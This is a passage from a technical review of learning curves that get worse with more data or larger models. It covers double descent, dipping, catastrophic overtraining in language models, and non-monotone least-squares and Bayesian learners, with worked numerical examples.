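With label noise, epoch-wise double descent appeared in ResNets on both CIFAR datasets and in the five-layer network on CIFAR-10. To show how it depends on model size, Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNets of three sizes on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. The large ResNet's test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and fell again. The medium-sized ResNet could only just fit the data by the end of training. Its test error fell and then rose, so it did best when training stopped early. The small ResNet's test error fell throughout training.

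The translation experiments are the most relevant to learning curves. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers of various sizes for 80,000 steps each to translate German into English, using either 4,000 or 18,000 sentence pairs from a collection of TED talks. The larger training set gave a lower test loss for most network sizes, but a higher one for some mid-sized networks. When they instead fixed the network size and varied the number of pairs, the test loss rose with more data over part of the range for both sizes they show.

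More training data has two competing effects on the curve of test loss against model size. It lowers the curve as a whole, but it also moves the peak to the right, because fitting a larger set exactly takes a larger model. For example, a transformer that can only just fit 18,000 sentence pairs is far past the threshold when trained on 4,000, and training can reach many exact fits, some of them smooth. With 18,000 pairs, the peak has moved to this model's size, and the model has essentially one exact fit, which has to match every awkward sentence.

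Whether the learning curve then rises depends on which effect is larger. For the five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, the two effects roughly cancelled, and over a range of widths, four times as much data brought no improvement. The learning curve is therefore flat for a stretch, and performance improves again once n is well past the EMC. Like the plateau before a phase transition, this flat stretch would make progressive sampling stop too soon.

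All of these networks trained to completion. In the same experiments, more data never hurt when the researchers stopped training at the best moment.

### The dispute over parameter counting

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, accept the curves of Belkin and colleagues but object to the horizontal axis, the parameter count. They re-examined the experiments that did not use neural networks. In the one on decision trees, Belkin and colleagues first increased the parameter count by adding leaves to a single tree. A tree can't have more leaves than there are training examples, so after reaching that limit they added more trees and averaged the trees' predictions. The error peaks exactly where they switched from adding leaves to adding trees. When Curth and colleagues varied the leaves with the number of trees fixed, the error followed a U or an L. When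 they varied the trees with the leaves fixed, it only fell. By switching earlier, they could move the peak or remove it.

They found the same pattern in gradient boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. The original experiment had first increased the number of boosting rounds, then switched to averaging several boosted models.

The switch is harder to see in linear regression because nobody makes it explicitly. Curth and colleagues prove that when there are more features than examples, minimum-norm least squares is equivalent to compressing the features into n directions without looking at the labels, where n is the number of examples, and then fitting n coefficients. Beyond the threshold, extra features therefore improve the directions but add no coefficients to fit. When they varied the number of directions and the number of surplus features separately,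 they again got ordinary curves, and by alternating between the two they could produce as many peaks as they liked.

They propose replacing the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. Each prediction of such a model is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the effective number is n times the average squared length of the weight vector on new inputs. The double descent curves become U-shaped when plotted against this number. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the calculation to neural networks on CIFAR-10 and reports that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions for unseen inputs. Earlier, *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) replaced the parameter count with effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. Among models with near-zero training loss, this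 measure tracked test performance well, although it is calculated from training data alone. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) likewise argues that, in the second descent, larger models fit equally well but can be more compressible.

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that the measure of Curth and colleagues is circular, because it defines complexity through the generalisation error and so rules out double descent by definition. The least-squares formula illustrates the objection. With isotropic features, the average squared length of the weights equals the factor by which the fit amplifies label noise. For n = 100 examples, the effective number of parameters is about 102 with 50 features, infinite with 100, 101 with 200 and 11 with 1,000. This number peaks where the error peaks because it measures the noise amplification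 that causes the error to peak. It is therefore a reasonable description of what the fitted model is doing, but not independent evidence that the textbook U-shaped curve is correct.

Their own measure looks at the features rather than the predictions. If φ(x) is the feature vector of input x, the complexity is

FC = 1 − E[ cos² of the angle between φ(x) and φ(x′) ]

for two random inputs x and x′. If all the feature vectors are parallel, the model has little freedom to treat inputs differently and the complexity is 0. If they are all at right angles, it is 1. For a network whose features change during training, they use the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and average over the training run, giving more weight to steps that reduced the loss more.

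When Allerbo and Schön put this measure on the horizontal axis, the second descent remained for random Fourier features and random forests. It vanished for neural networks and gradient boosting, because beyond some size the larger models had lower complexity. On MNIST, the neural networks' second descent began exactly where Belkin and colleagues had switched from reused initial weights to random ones, and Allerbo and Schön suspect it is an artefact of that switch. The switch can't be the whole explanation, because the peak remained when the original study used random starts. Allerbo and Schön's own CIFAR experiment, which used random starts throughout, also showed a double descent in the number of hidden units, and it disappeared only when they plotted their complexity measure instead.

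So the answer depends on the model and on the definition of complexity. An engineer chooses a network's width but cannot set its complexity in advance, so the peak in width still matters in practice. The dispute matters even less for learning curves, because their horizontal axis is the number of training examples, which everybody counts in the same way, and the least-squares learning curve peaks while the number of features stays fixed.

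### A compression account

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, ask which part of the test loss produces the peak. They use the log-loss, −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. This is also the length of the shortest code for that answer under the model's probabilities, so the excess loss measures how much code the model wastes. They prove that the excess is at most the sum of four terms:

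- the change in excess loss when the true distribution replaces the closest one that the model class contains;
- the batch regret, which is the worst-case cost to even the best possible predictor of not knowing which member of the class is correct;
- the extra worst-case cost of a particular Bayesian predictor, which averages over all plausible settings of the weights;
- the largest gap between the loss of a single fitted model and the loss of that Bayesian average.

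The batch regret can never fall as the model class grows, so it can't explain a second descent. Cheng and Spiegel suspect that the last term does. Near the threshold, training produces a single contorted fit, whereas a Bayesian average would spread its weight over many fits.

They tested this on five-layer convolutional networks of different widths. To represent the single fitted model, they trained eight ordinary networks at each width with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For the Bayesian average, they combined predictions from eight runs of a noisy variant of SGD that samples the weights instead of optimising them. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the loss of the ordinary networks peaked near the threshold, while the loss of the Bayesian average had no pronounced peak.

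The first term could still have contributed, so they repeated the experiment with entirely random labels. The best prediction is then a probability of 1/10 for every class, which gives an average loss of ln 10, or about 2.303. A network can represent this prediction exactly by setting its last layer to zero, which makes the first term zero. At width 14, the Bayesian average achieved this loss of 2.303, while the ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they made confident predictions that were wrong.

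This is good evidence that much of the peak comes from relying on one fitted model. It agrees with the least-squares analysis, where variance causes the peak, and with an earlier observation by Nakkiran and colleagues that combining five networks helps most near the threshold. But the theorem gives only an upper bound, the sampling is approximate, and Cheng and Spiegel did not estimate the two middle terms or the largest gap. Averaging ordinary SGD networks also helped. With 20% noise, the peak was gone once they combined 32 networks. With random labels, a smaller peak remained even with 16.

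The experiment also shows that parameter count is a poor way to predict the threshold in a convolutional network, which reuses the same weights across the whole image. A network of width 14 has about 76,000 weights, but the rule that worked for Belkin and colleagues, examples times classes, would put the threshold at 500,000.

### Training time and noisy labels

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (January 2026), Kubo, Uda and Iida gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label. They trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers and tracked the loss separately on correctly and wrongly labelled images.

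The seven-layer network learned only the correctly labelled images for the first 100 epochs. From then until about epoch 7,000, it also fitted the wrong labels, and the test loss rose. The test loss then fell, although the network still fitted the wrong labels well. The average responses to correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class diverged, mostly in the later layers. Kubo and colleagues think that a small part of the network comes to handle the general patterns while the rest memorises the exceptions. They also point to one neuron in the second layer whose response became extremely large just as the test loss began to fall. The link is tentative, because such neurons also appeared late in training in smaller networks that had no second descent.

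Crossing the interpolation threshold is apparently not enough to bring the error down again. The two smaller networks trained for up to a million epochs and fitted the data about as well as the large one, yet neither had a second descent. The test loss rose for the three-layer network but not for the five-layer one. Kubo and colleagues call this consistent with the large, intermediate and small regimes of the 2019 study, but in that study the error rose for the medium-sized network and only fell for the smallest.

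### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by learning to remove noise from them. Its training is a regression problem, in which the network sees a noisy image and predicts the noise. Large diffusion models that train for too long start to reproduce their training images, even though very large networks generalise well in ordinary regression.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, attribute the difference to m, the number of times each image appears with new noise. In ordinary regression, each input comes with one target, so m = 1. Typical training runs for a diffusion model use each image about 2,000 times. To make the problem tractable, they fixed m noise patterns per image in advance. They derived exact curves for a model with p random features, and also trained image networks with 29,000 to 240 million weights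 on small greyscale photographs of faces.

In the random-features model, the test loss falls until p is about n, rises to a peak at p = nm, and then falls again. For m of 2 or more, it can settle above its earlier minimum. The image networks behaved similarly. With 2,048 images of 1,024 pixels and m = 8, the network had about 16.8 million noise values to match, and its test loss peaked when it had about that many weights.

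Urfin and colleagues call this overfitting malign. Past the peak, the variance falls, as in regression, but the bias grows because larger networks come closer to the exact solution to the training problem, which is the wrong function. With unlimited noise patterns and a finite set of images, that solution steers every noisy input back towards one of the training images. With m in the thousands, the peak lies at sizes that nobody trains, so real diffusion models are on the long rise before it. Stopping early removes the rise, and the largest networks then have the lowest test loss.

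The same scalings also give a learning curve. For fixed p and m, the loss in the random-features model peaks at n = p/m and then falls until n is about p. With a million features and m = 2,000, the loss would peak at 500 images and then fall until there were about a million. More images should therefore help for any realistic dataset, even though a larger unregularised model may not.

### Does it matter for large models?

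Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent is an edge case with little bearing on practice. They point out that it generally does not appear in studies of how the loss of language models and vision transformers changes with scale. Their two reasons are that the parameter count is a poor measure of complexity and that practitioners regularise their models, deliberately or through the way they train them. Both also co-wrote the 2023 critique of parameter counting, so they already held a position on the question.

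The observation about language models seems right, but the main reason is probably that data are plentiful relative to the model, rather than regularisation. Language models in such studies are typically trained on most of their text only about once. They never come close to fitting it exactly, so n stays far above the EMC, where the conjecture of Nakkiran and colleagues itself predicts that a larger model does better. Belkin and colleagues made a similar point about ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in a thousand classes. By their rule, a network would need around a billion weights to fit it exactly, more than many ImageNet models had. Cheng and Spiegel's results with convolutional networks suggest that this estimate is much too high, but the reasoning holds wherever there is enough data relative to the model.

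It fails where a large model makes many passes over a small dataset, as in the translation experiments and the training of diffusion models. Good tuning usually removes the peak. *Deep double descent*, OpenAI's summary of the 2019 study, which was partly carried out at the company, associates the effect with models trained without early stopping or regularisation. In the study itself, however, ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 without label noise had a model-wise peak even when the researchers stopped each run at its best point.

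Jeffares and van der Schaar's claim therefore holds for large models that train once through abundant data, and is weaker for everything else. Someone measuring a learning curve can check which case applies by recording the training error at each anchor. If the error is near zero at the small anchors and clearly above zero at the large ones, the curve has crossed the interpolation threshold between them, and a rise or flat stretch there may be temporary.

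## Dipping, where more data makes a learner permanently worse

For some learners, error may fall at first but then rises and stays above its earlier low point however many examples they get. This differs from a peak, after which error comes back down as the training set keeps growing. Learners that dip do best on average at some finite n. Loog and Duin (2012) named this behaviour in *The Dipping Phenomenon*. Formally, a learning curve C dips if there are a size m and a gap ε > 0 such that C(n) ≥ C(m) + ε for every sufficiently large n.

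### A worked example

The nearest-centroid classifier averages the training inputs of each class and gives a new input the label of the closer average. Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line. Class B is always at x = −1. Class A is at x = 1 with probability 0.8 and at x = −20 with probability 0.2. A fixed threshold at 0, with A on the right, misclassifies only the class A inputs at x = −20, so its error is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, the lowest any single threshold can achieve.

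Now give the classifier k examples of each class. The average for B is always −1. If j of the k examples of A are strays, the average for A is 1 − 21j/k. As long as this is above −1, the boundary falls between −1 and 1 and the error is 0.10. Once it drops below −1, the classifier puts A on the left. It then gets the strays right but everything at x = 1 wrong, and the error is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The switch comes when j/k passes 2/21, or about 0.095, so the expected error is

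0.40 − 0.30 · P(j/k < 2/21).

The true share of strays is 0.2, so strays almost always make up more than 0.095 of a large sample, though a small sample often contains none.

| Examples per class | Chance of a good boundary | Expected error | Expected squared distance, class A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 141 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.208 | 106 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.302 | 85 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.368 | 78 |
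| 11 | 0.32 | 0.303 | 77 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.379 | 74 |
| 22 | 0.15 | 0.354 | 74 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.394 | 72 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.400 | 71 |

The rise is jagged because j is a whole number. One stray is enough to flip the classifier with ten examples, but it takes two with eleven, so the error drops before climbing again. The same thing happens at 22 examples.

The last column shows the expected squared distance between a new member of class A and the average for A. The average minimises this distance on the training set. On new data, the distance is σ²(1 + 1/k), the usual curve for estimating a mean, which falls as k grows. The learner therefore keeps improving on the quantity it minimises while its error rate gets worse.

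### What has to go wrong

Loog and Viering give two conditions for dipping: the model class is misspecified, and the learner optimises a different measure from the one the learning curve shows. The example meets the first because class A lies on both sides of class B, so no single threshold classifies every point correctly. It meets the second because the classifier minimises squared distance while the curve shows the error rate.

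Such a mismatch is normal because the error rate is hard to minimise directly, and most classifiers minimise a surrogate loss instead, such as the SVM's hinge loss. Viering and Loog show a one-dimensional problem on which the SVM, logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis and the pseudo-Fisher classifier all dip. These classifiers can find the best linear rule with two examples, but they converge to a worse one as the amount of data grows without limit.

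A consistent learner cannot dip. Its risk approaches the lowest risk that any predictor can achieve, and no earlier point on its curve can lie below that level, because each point is an average of the risks of actual predictors. After any rise, the curve therefore returns to its earlier low or gets arbitrarily close to it. The same argument applies to a learner whose risk approaches the best value within a misspecified class. In the example, the error of a learner that chose the threshold and direction with the fewest training mistakes would approach 0.10. Its error could still rise temporarily, since Loog and colleagues showed that expected performance can worsen even without a mismatch.

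The condition on the model class requires more than that the class contain a good decision rule. For a surrogate such as the squared loss, the class must contain the function that minimises that loss over all functions. If the strays lie at +20 instead of −20, a threshold at 0 makes no mistakes, yet the nearest-centroid classifier still dips, from an expected error of 0.08 with one example per class to 0.40 with unlimited data. The strays pull the average for A to 4.8 and the boundary to 1.9, past the main body of the class. Least squares on labels of +1 and −1 also fails, because the function that minimises the squared loss here is not a straight line. With unlimited data, its fitted value at x = 1 is −0.07.

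The two conditions do not guarantee a dip. If the strays lie at −5, the expected error is again 0.160 with one example per class and 0.208 with two. But the average for A now settles at −0.2, on the correct side of B, and the error falls to 0.10. The two problems have the same expected error at the first two anchors but opposite outcomes, so extrapolating from those anchors alone cannot distinguish them.

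### How bad it can get

Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) proved in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* that, for any convex surrogate loss, there are problems on which some linear classifier has an error close to zero but the one that minimises the surrogate loss has an error close to 1.

Their example needs only four points on a line. Most of the data, a share 1 − ν, lie very close to zero: half at x = M with label +1 and half at x = −M with label −1. The remaining share ν lies far out on the wrong sides, half at x = −1 with label +1 and half at x = 1 with label −1. Predicting +1 to the right of zero gives an error of ν. But a convex loss charges little for mistakes near zero and a lot for mistakes far out. By symmetry, the learner only has to choose a slope w for the function w·x. For the usual surrogates, the best slope has the same sign as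 the average of yx, which is

(1 − ν)M − ν.

If M is below ν/(1 − ν), this is negative, and the learner gets everything wrong except the outliers. With ν = 0.05 and M = 0.04, the good rule has an error of 0.05 and the surrogate's minimiser has an error of 0.95.

Ben-David and colleagues compare rules on the full distribution without drawing a learning curve, but the example implies one. A learner trained on one example of each class, which puts the boundary midway between them, has an expected error of about 0.09, but with unlimited data its error is 0.95.

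The damage is limited if most of the data lies far from the good rule's boundary. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1, and a share ν of them lies on the wrong side of the boundary or within a distance M of it. Minimising the hinge loss then gives an error of less than (1 + 1/M)ν, which is 0.11 for ν = 0.01 and M = 0.1. No convex loss can improve on this guarantee by more than a factor of about two, and for the squared hinge loss the worst case grows with 1/M² instead of 1/M.

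### Cases that fit less neatly

Both reviews list further examples, and several of them count as dipping only under a loose reading.

One reported case involves C4.5, a program that builds decision trees by choosing one feature at a time. *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law* (Frey and Fisher, 1999) used C4.5 to argue that error falls with diminishing returns as data are added. Yet the reviews report that in one of the paper's synthetic problems, test error rose as the training set grew. The label in that problem was the parity of all the binary features, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. Frey and Fisher blamed the greedy search. This is plausible because no feature is informative until the tree has tested all the others, so choosing them one at a time is close to guessing. But a deep enough tree can represent parity exactly, so the model class is not misspecified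 in the ordinary sense. The rise was also seen only over the measured range, so it doesn't show what happens once the training set contains every combination of features.

Nearest-neighbour anomaly detectors score an input by its distance to the closest training examples. Researchers usually judge them by the AUC, the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal input. The AUC can fall as the training set grows, and Loog and Viering count this as dipping because the detector does not optimise the AUC. If 1% of the data are anomalies, a sample of ten contains one about 10% of the time, while a sample of 1,000 almost always does, and any new anomaly near it then looks normal. A denser sample also leaves less empty space around the anomalies. However, the detector minimises no loss, so "mismatch" does not fit this case well.

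In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, and the error is often lowest before it has used the whole pool. Viering and Loog suggest that choosing a subset may be worthwhile even when every label is available, or that the rule for choosing examples may happen to match the error rate better than the training loss does. The chosen examples are not a random sample, so the resulting curve is not a learning curve in the sense of C(n).

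Negative transfer is the harm that data from a related problem, the source, can do to performance on the target problem. Here too the reviews say only that one can interpret it as dipping, with the mismatch coming from training on both kinds of data and testing on one. A small calculation shows the resemblance. Suppose a learner estimates the mean of a target population with variance 1 from ten target examples and n source examples, and the source mean is off by 0.5. If it simply averages them all, its expected squared error is

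1/(10 + n) + (0.5n/(10 + n))².

The error is 0.100 without source data, falls to 0.090 with three source examples, then rises to 0.216 with 100 and approaches 0.25 as more are added. The curve has exactly the shape of a dip, but n counts examples from the wrong distribution. More target data would bring the error back down.

Viering and Loog describe a time-series case by Meng and Xie in which the examples also don't all come from one distribution. The noise changes at every time step, and ordinary least squares dips even though its model of the trend is adequate. Fitting by likelihood, which accounts for the changing noise, removes the dipping.

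### Language models that become harder to fine-tune

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of general text and then fine-tune it, for example on instructions paired with good answers. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving with more pretraining. After instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of words) scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and also did worse on standard benchmarks. Its overall performance was at the level of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter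 model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to any later change. They derive this for a two-layer linear network, which learns the components of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a component of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². Adding random noise of variance γ² to the weights after pretraining then raises the loss by 2dγ²σ for each learned component, where d is the input dimension. Learning a component weaker than 2dγ² therefore raises the loss after noise more than it lowers it, so once the network reaches these components, further pretraining makes the noisy network worse.

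This looks like dipping in a two-stage learner. Pretraining minimises the loss on general text, but the curve shows performance after fine-tuning. The damage is also permanent in the linear model, but nobody has established that it is permanent in real models. The decline in OLMo-1B begins at about 2.5 trillion tokens, and the measurements end at 3 trillion.

It is also unclear whether the data are responsible. A longer pretraining run has more steps as well as more text, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, usually shrinks towards the end. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the effect to this shrinking rather than to the number of tokens alone. In SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of the run, fine-tuning began to do much more damage exactly when the rate started to fall. Rofin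 and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The shrinking can't fully explain the effect, because Springer and colleagues also pretrained small models from scratch, reducing the learning rate to zero in every run, and still found it. Even with the fine-tuning learning rate tuned for each model, longer pretraining eventually raised the loss on general text for four of six fine-tuning tasks, and the loss on the task itself for two.

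*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports a related loss of stability in MultiBERT, an older language model, but MultiBERT was trained on the same text about 100 times. Later checkpoints came after more passes over that text, so the result describes a training curve rather than a learning curve.

Changes to the training procedure can delay or weaken catastrophic overtraining. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained 60-million-parameter models on up to 192 billion tokens. With a standard optimiser, the models became more fragile on several fine-tuning tasks as their pretraining loss fell. With an optimiser that favours weights whose loss changes little when they are disturbed, results after fine-tuning kept improving throughout. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced the degradation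 in existing OLMo-1B checkpoints by changing only the fine-tuning, either mixing pretraining text into the data or switching gradually from one loss to the other. Catastrophic overtraining is therefore best described as a possible dip for particular combinations of pretraining and fine-tuning, and the evidence does not support a general limit on how much text is useful.

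## Learners that get worse on the very loss they minimise

Dipping requires a learner that minimises one loss while its learning curve shows another, but a curve can be non-monotone even when the two losses are the same. In 2019, Viering, Mey and Loog posed the monotonicity of learning as an open problem at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), with examples of simple learners whose expected performance gets worse with more data. Loog and colleagues proved in a longer paper later that year that this can happen to several standard learners at any sample size.

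Their theorems concern empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training set. They consider linear predictors without an intercept, with inputs that can lie anywhere in some region around zero. For every n, one more example raises the expected loss on some distribution. This holds for the squared, absolute and hinge losses, when the learner is evaluated on new data with the same loss it minimised in training. These learners are therefore not even weakly monotone. Loog and colleagues prove the same for fitting the variance of a normal distribution with a known mean by maximum likelihood.

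Peaking cannot explain these results, because a peak occurs near the sample size at which the learner can only just fit its data, and here a learner with a single weight can get worse after a million examples. Dipping cannot explain them either, because the training loss and the plotted loss are the same.

All the proofs use a distribution with one common example and one rare one. If the rare example is rare enough, only training sets that contain it once or not at all matter. Let D(n) be the loss on the common example when a training set of size n contains the rare one exactly once. If the learner fits the common example perfectly in the absence of the rare one, the expected loss rises from n to n + 1 whenever

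(n + 1)·D(n + 1) > n·D(n),

provided that the rare example has a small enough probability. The chance of having the rare example in the training set grows in proportion to n, so the damage it does must shrink at least as fast as 1/n to compensate.

### One rare point in a least-squares fit

Suppose a learner fits a line y = βx through the origin by least squares. Each data point is (1, 1) with probability p = 0.00001 and (0.1, 1) with probability 1 − p. No line through the origin passes through both points, so the model is misspecified.

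A training set without the rare point gives a slope of 10. This line predicts the common point exactly but misses the rare one by 9, which contributes 81p to the expected loss. If the training set contains the rare point once, the slope is

β = (0.9 + 0.1n) / (0.99 + 0.01n),

and the squared error on the common point is 0.81/(0.99 + 0.01n)². The chance of such a training set is about np as long as np is far below 1, so the learning curve is approximately

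C(n) ≈ p[81 + 0.81n/(0.99 + 0.01n)²].

The last column of the table uses the exact probabilities, including those of training sets with several rare points.

| n | Chance of any rare point | Slope with one rare point | Squared error on the common point with that slope | Expected loss, divided by p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 1.74 | 0.68 | 87.8 |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 3.96 | 0.36 | 99.2 |
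| 99 | 0.001 | 5.45 | 0.21 | 101.4 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 6.99 | 0.09 | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 9.18 | 0.007 | 87.6 |
| 9,000 | 0.09 | 9.90 | 0.0001 | 81.8 |
| unlimited | 1 | – | – | 80.9 |

The expected loss rises by about 24% between n = 1 and n = 99, and the learner needs roughly 9,000 examples to do as well as it did with one. The absolute change is small, from 0.0008 to 0.0010.

A point's weight in fitting the slope depends on the square of its input, which is 1 for the rare point and 0.01 for the common one, so one rare point counts as much as 100 common ones. In a training set of ten, one rare point lowers the slope to 1.74, and the line then predicts 0.17 instead of 1 at the common input, which makes up almost all new data. Going from one example to ten makes the training set ten times as likely to include a rare point but hardly reduces the error that point causes. The error shrinks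 faster than the chance of a rare point grows only once the common points begin to outweigh the rare one.

Moving the common point closer to zero delays the recovery. If its input is c instead of 0.1, the approximate curve peaks at n = 1/c² − 1, which is 9,999 for c = 0.01. So no sample size is large enough to rule out further worsening on every distribution, even though least squares eventually recovers for each value of c.

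Chen, Loog and Krijthe (2023), in *Explaining Two Strange Learning Curves*, split the expected loss for the same two points into bias and variance, using p = 0.001. The squared bias falls with more data, but the variance rises by more. They also show that the variance could not rise if the outputs followed y = βx + e, with noise e that has mean zero and does not depend on x. The variance of the fitted slope would then be the noise variance times the average of 1/Σxᵢ², and that sum can only grow as points are added. In the two-point problem the outputs contain no noise, but their distance from the best line depends entirely on x.

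Adding an intercept does not remove the problem. Loog and colleagues calculated an exact learning curve for least squares with an intercept on three points, and it also rises, but they could not prove a general result for learners with an intercept.

### A curve that never stops rising and falling

With the absolute loss, a single distribution can produce a learning curve with rises at arbitrarily large training set sizes. One example uses the same two points but gives the rare one probability 0.1. The learner now minimises the sum of |βxᵢ − 1|, and the solution always passes through one of the points, so the slope β is either 10 or 1. It is 10 if the rare point makes up less than one eleventh of the training set, and 1 otherwise.

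The slope of 1 is better, with an expected loss of 0.81 against 0.90. The learning curve is therefore

C(n) = 0.81 + 0.09 · P(fewer than n/11 rare points).

With up to 11 examples, only a training set with no rare points gives the worse slope, and such a set becomes less likely as n grows. At n = 12, a training set with one rare point also gives the worse slope, so the chance of the worse slope jumps from 0.31 to 0.66 and the expected loss rises from 0.838 to 0.869. The expected loss then falls to 0.841 at n = 22 and jumps to 0.863 at n = 23.

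Chen and colleagues prove that such a jump follows every eleventh example, however large n becomes. Each time, the bad training sets that become possible add more probability than the existing ones lose. The curve never becomes monotone, but the jumps eventually become negligible because the rare point's true share of 0.1 is slightly more than one eleventh.

The hinge loss produces a similar switch. Loog and colleagues put a common point and a rare point, with opposite labels, on the same side of zero, so a line through the origin can classify only one of them correctly. If the rare point is much further from zero, it determines the slope until there are enough common points to outweigh it. Up to then, the loss on the common point does not shrink, while the chance that the training set includes the rare point keeps growing.

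### Bayesian learners with a correct prior

The problem-average curve of a Bayesian learner never rises if the prior and the model are correct. This holds for any loss, as long as the learner makes the prediction with the lowest expected loss given its data. It follows from the total evidence theorem. The learner can always ignore an extra observation and predict as before, so the best use of that observation cannot be worse on average.

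The curve for a single problem can still rise, and the earlier example of a fair coin and a uniform prior shows how long the harm can last. After k heads in n flips, the learner's probability of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For a fair coin, the expected log loss is:

| Flips seen | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.765 |
| 3 | 0.764 |
| 10 | 0.732 |
| 100 | 0.698 |

The first two flips make the predictions worse. The loss starts to fall with the third flip but never drops below its starting value. The model is correct, since the prior allows a fair coin. Viering and Loog, who take the example from Grünwald and Kotłowski, note that a similar construction works for practically any Bayesian estimation task. It only requires a problem where the prior's first guess is already the best one. A ridge penalty acts much like a prior and can also make a falling curve rise.

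### When the Bayesian model is wrong

The total evidence theorem no longer applies when the model is wrong. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014, with a shorter journal version in 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen simulated a linear regression in which only the assumption about noise was wrong. They tossed a fair coin for each example. On heads, the inputs and the output were zero. On tails, the inputs were standard normal, and the output was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs plus normal noise with variance 1/20. The learner averaged over linear models with 0 to 50 features, each of which assumed that the noise variance was the same for every example.

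Although the correct regression function is in this model class and the zero examples lie exactly on it, the learner gave more and more weight to models with many useless features, and its squared error became far worse than that of the best four-feature model. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and even later when the class included models with up to 100 features. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with infinitely many features, though their simulations cannot prove this. In the same experiment with constant noise, standard Bayes did very well, and the additional features made almost no difference.

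The learner's log loss stayed good throughout, and could even be lower than that of the best single model in the class. This is probably because an average over many complicated models can imitate the uneven noise. The models all predict nearly the same output when the inputs are zero but differ elsewhere, so their average is confident at zero and uncertain elsewhere, as it should be. The squared error depends only on the centre of the prediction, which is poor.

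Bayes' rule works with the log loss and the curve shows squared error, so this example is not a pure case of a learner getting worse on its own loss. Unlike in the usual mismatch between losses, though, the single model with the lowest expected log loss also has the lowest expected squared error, so a learner that settled on that model would do well on both.

Their remedy, SafeBayes, weakens the influence of the data. It raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

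posterior ∝ prior × likelihoodᵑ

Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. To choose η, SafeBayes goes through the training set in order and predicts each example from those before it. It scores these predictions by the loss of individual models drawn from the posterior, or of the model with the posterior's average parameters, instead of the loss of the averaged prediction. This removes the advantage that the averaged prediction gained by imitating the noise.

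In the experiment where half of the examples were zero, SafeBayes needed about twice as many examples as in the one with constant noise to reach the same squared error. It could hardly have done better, since the zero examples contained almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes in the experiments that averaged over models. When Grünwald and van Ommen fixed the number of features at 50, the learning curve of one version of SafeBayes still rose, but by less. They call their test problem "evilly chosen", and found smaller versions of the same effects when the easy examples were close to zero rather than exactly zero. It is unclear how often real data cause this kind of failure.

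Gaussian process regression can get worse with more data even on the problem-average curve. This method puts the prior directly on functions, treating the unknown function's values at any set of inputs as jointly normal. A covariance function sets how strongly the values at two inputs are related. *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* (Sollich, 2001) analysed a "student" that learns from data produced by a "teacher" with a different covariance function or noise level.

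When inputs have d entries of +1 or −1 and d is large, the student learns in stages. It first learns the linear part of the function, from a number of examples proportional to d, then the products of pairs of entries, from a number proportional to d², and so on. Between stages, the curve flattens at levels that do not depend on the student. During each stage, the parts that the student has not yet learned act as noise. If the student assumes too little noise, it overfits, and the error peaks when there are about as many examples as coefficients to learn at that stage. This is the least-squares peak again, and it can recur any number of times. In simulations with only ten entries per input, Sollich found up to three peaks. Peaks can occur even if the student knows the teacher's true noise level, because how much unlearned structure it expects also depends on its covariance function.

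In the follow-up *Can Gaussian Process Regression Be Made Robust Against Model Mismatch?* (2004), Sollich let the student tune its noise level and length scale (the distance over which the function changes noticeably) by evidence maximisation, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. According to Viering and Loog, the repeated peaks disappeared and the learning curve became monotone.

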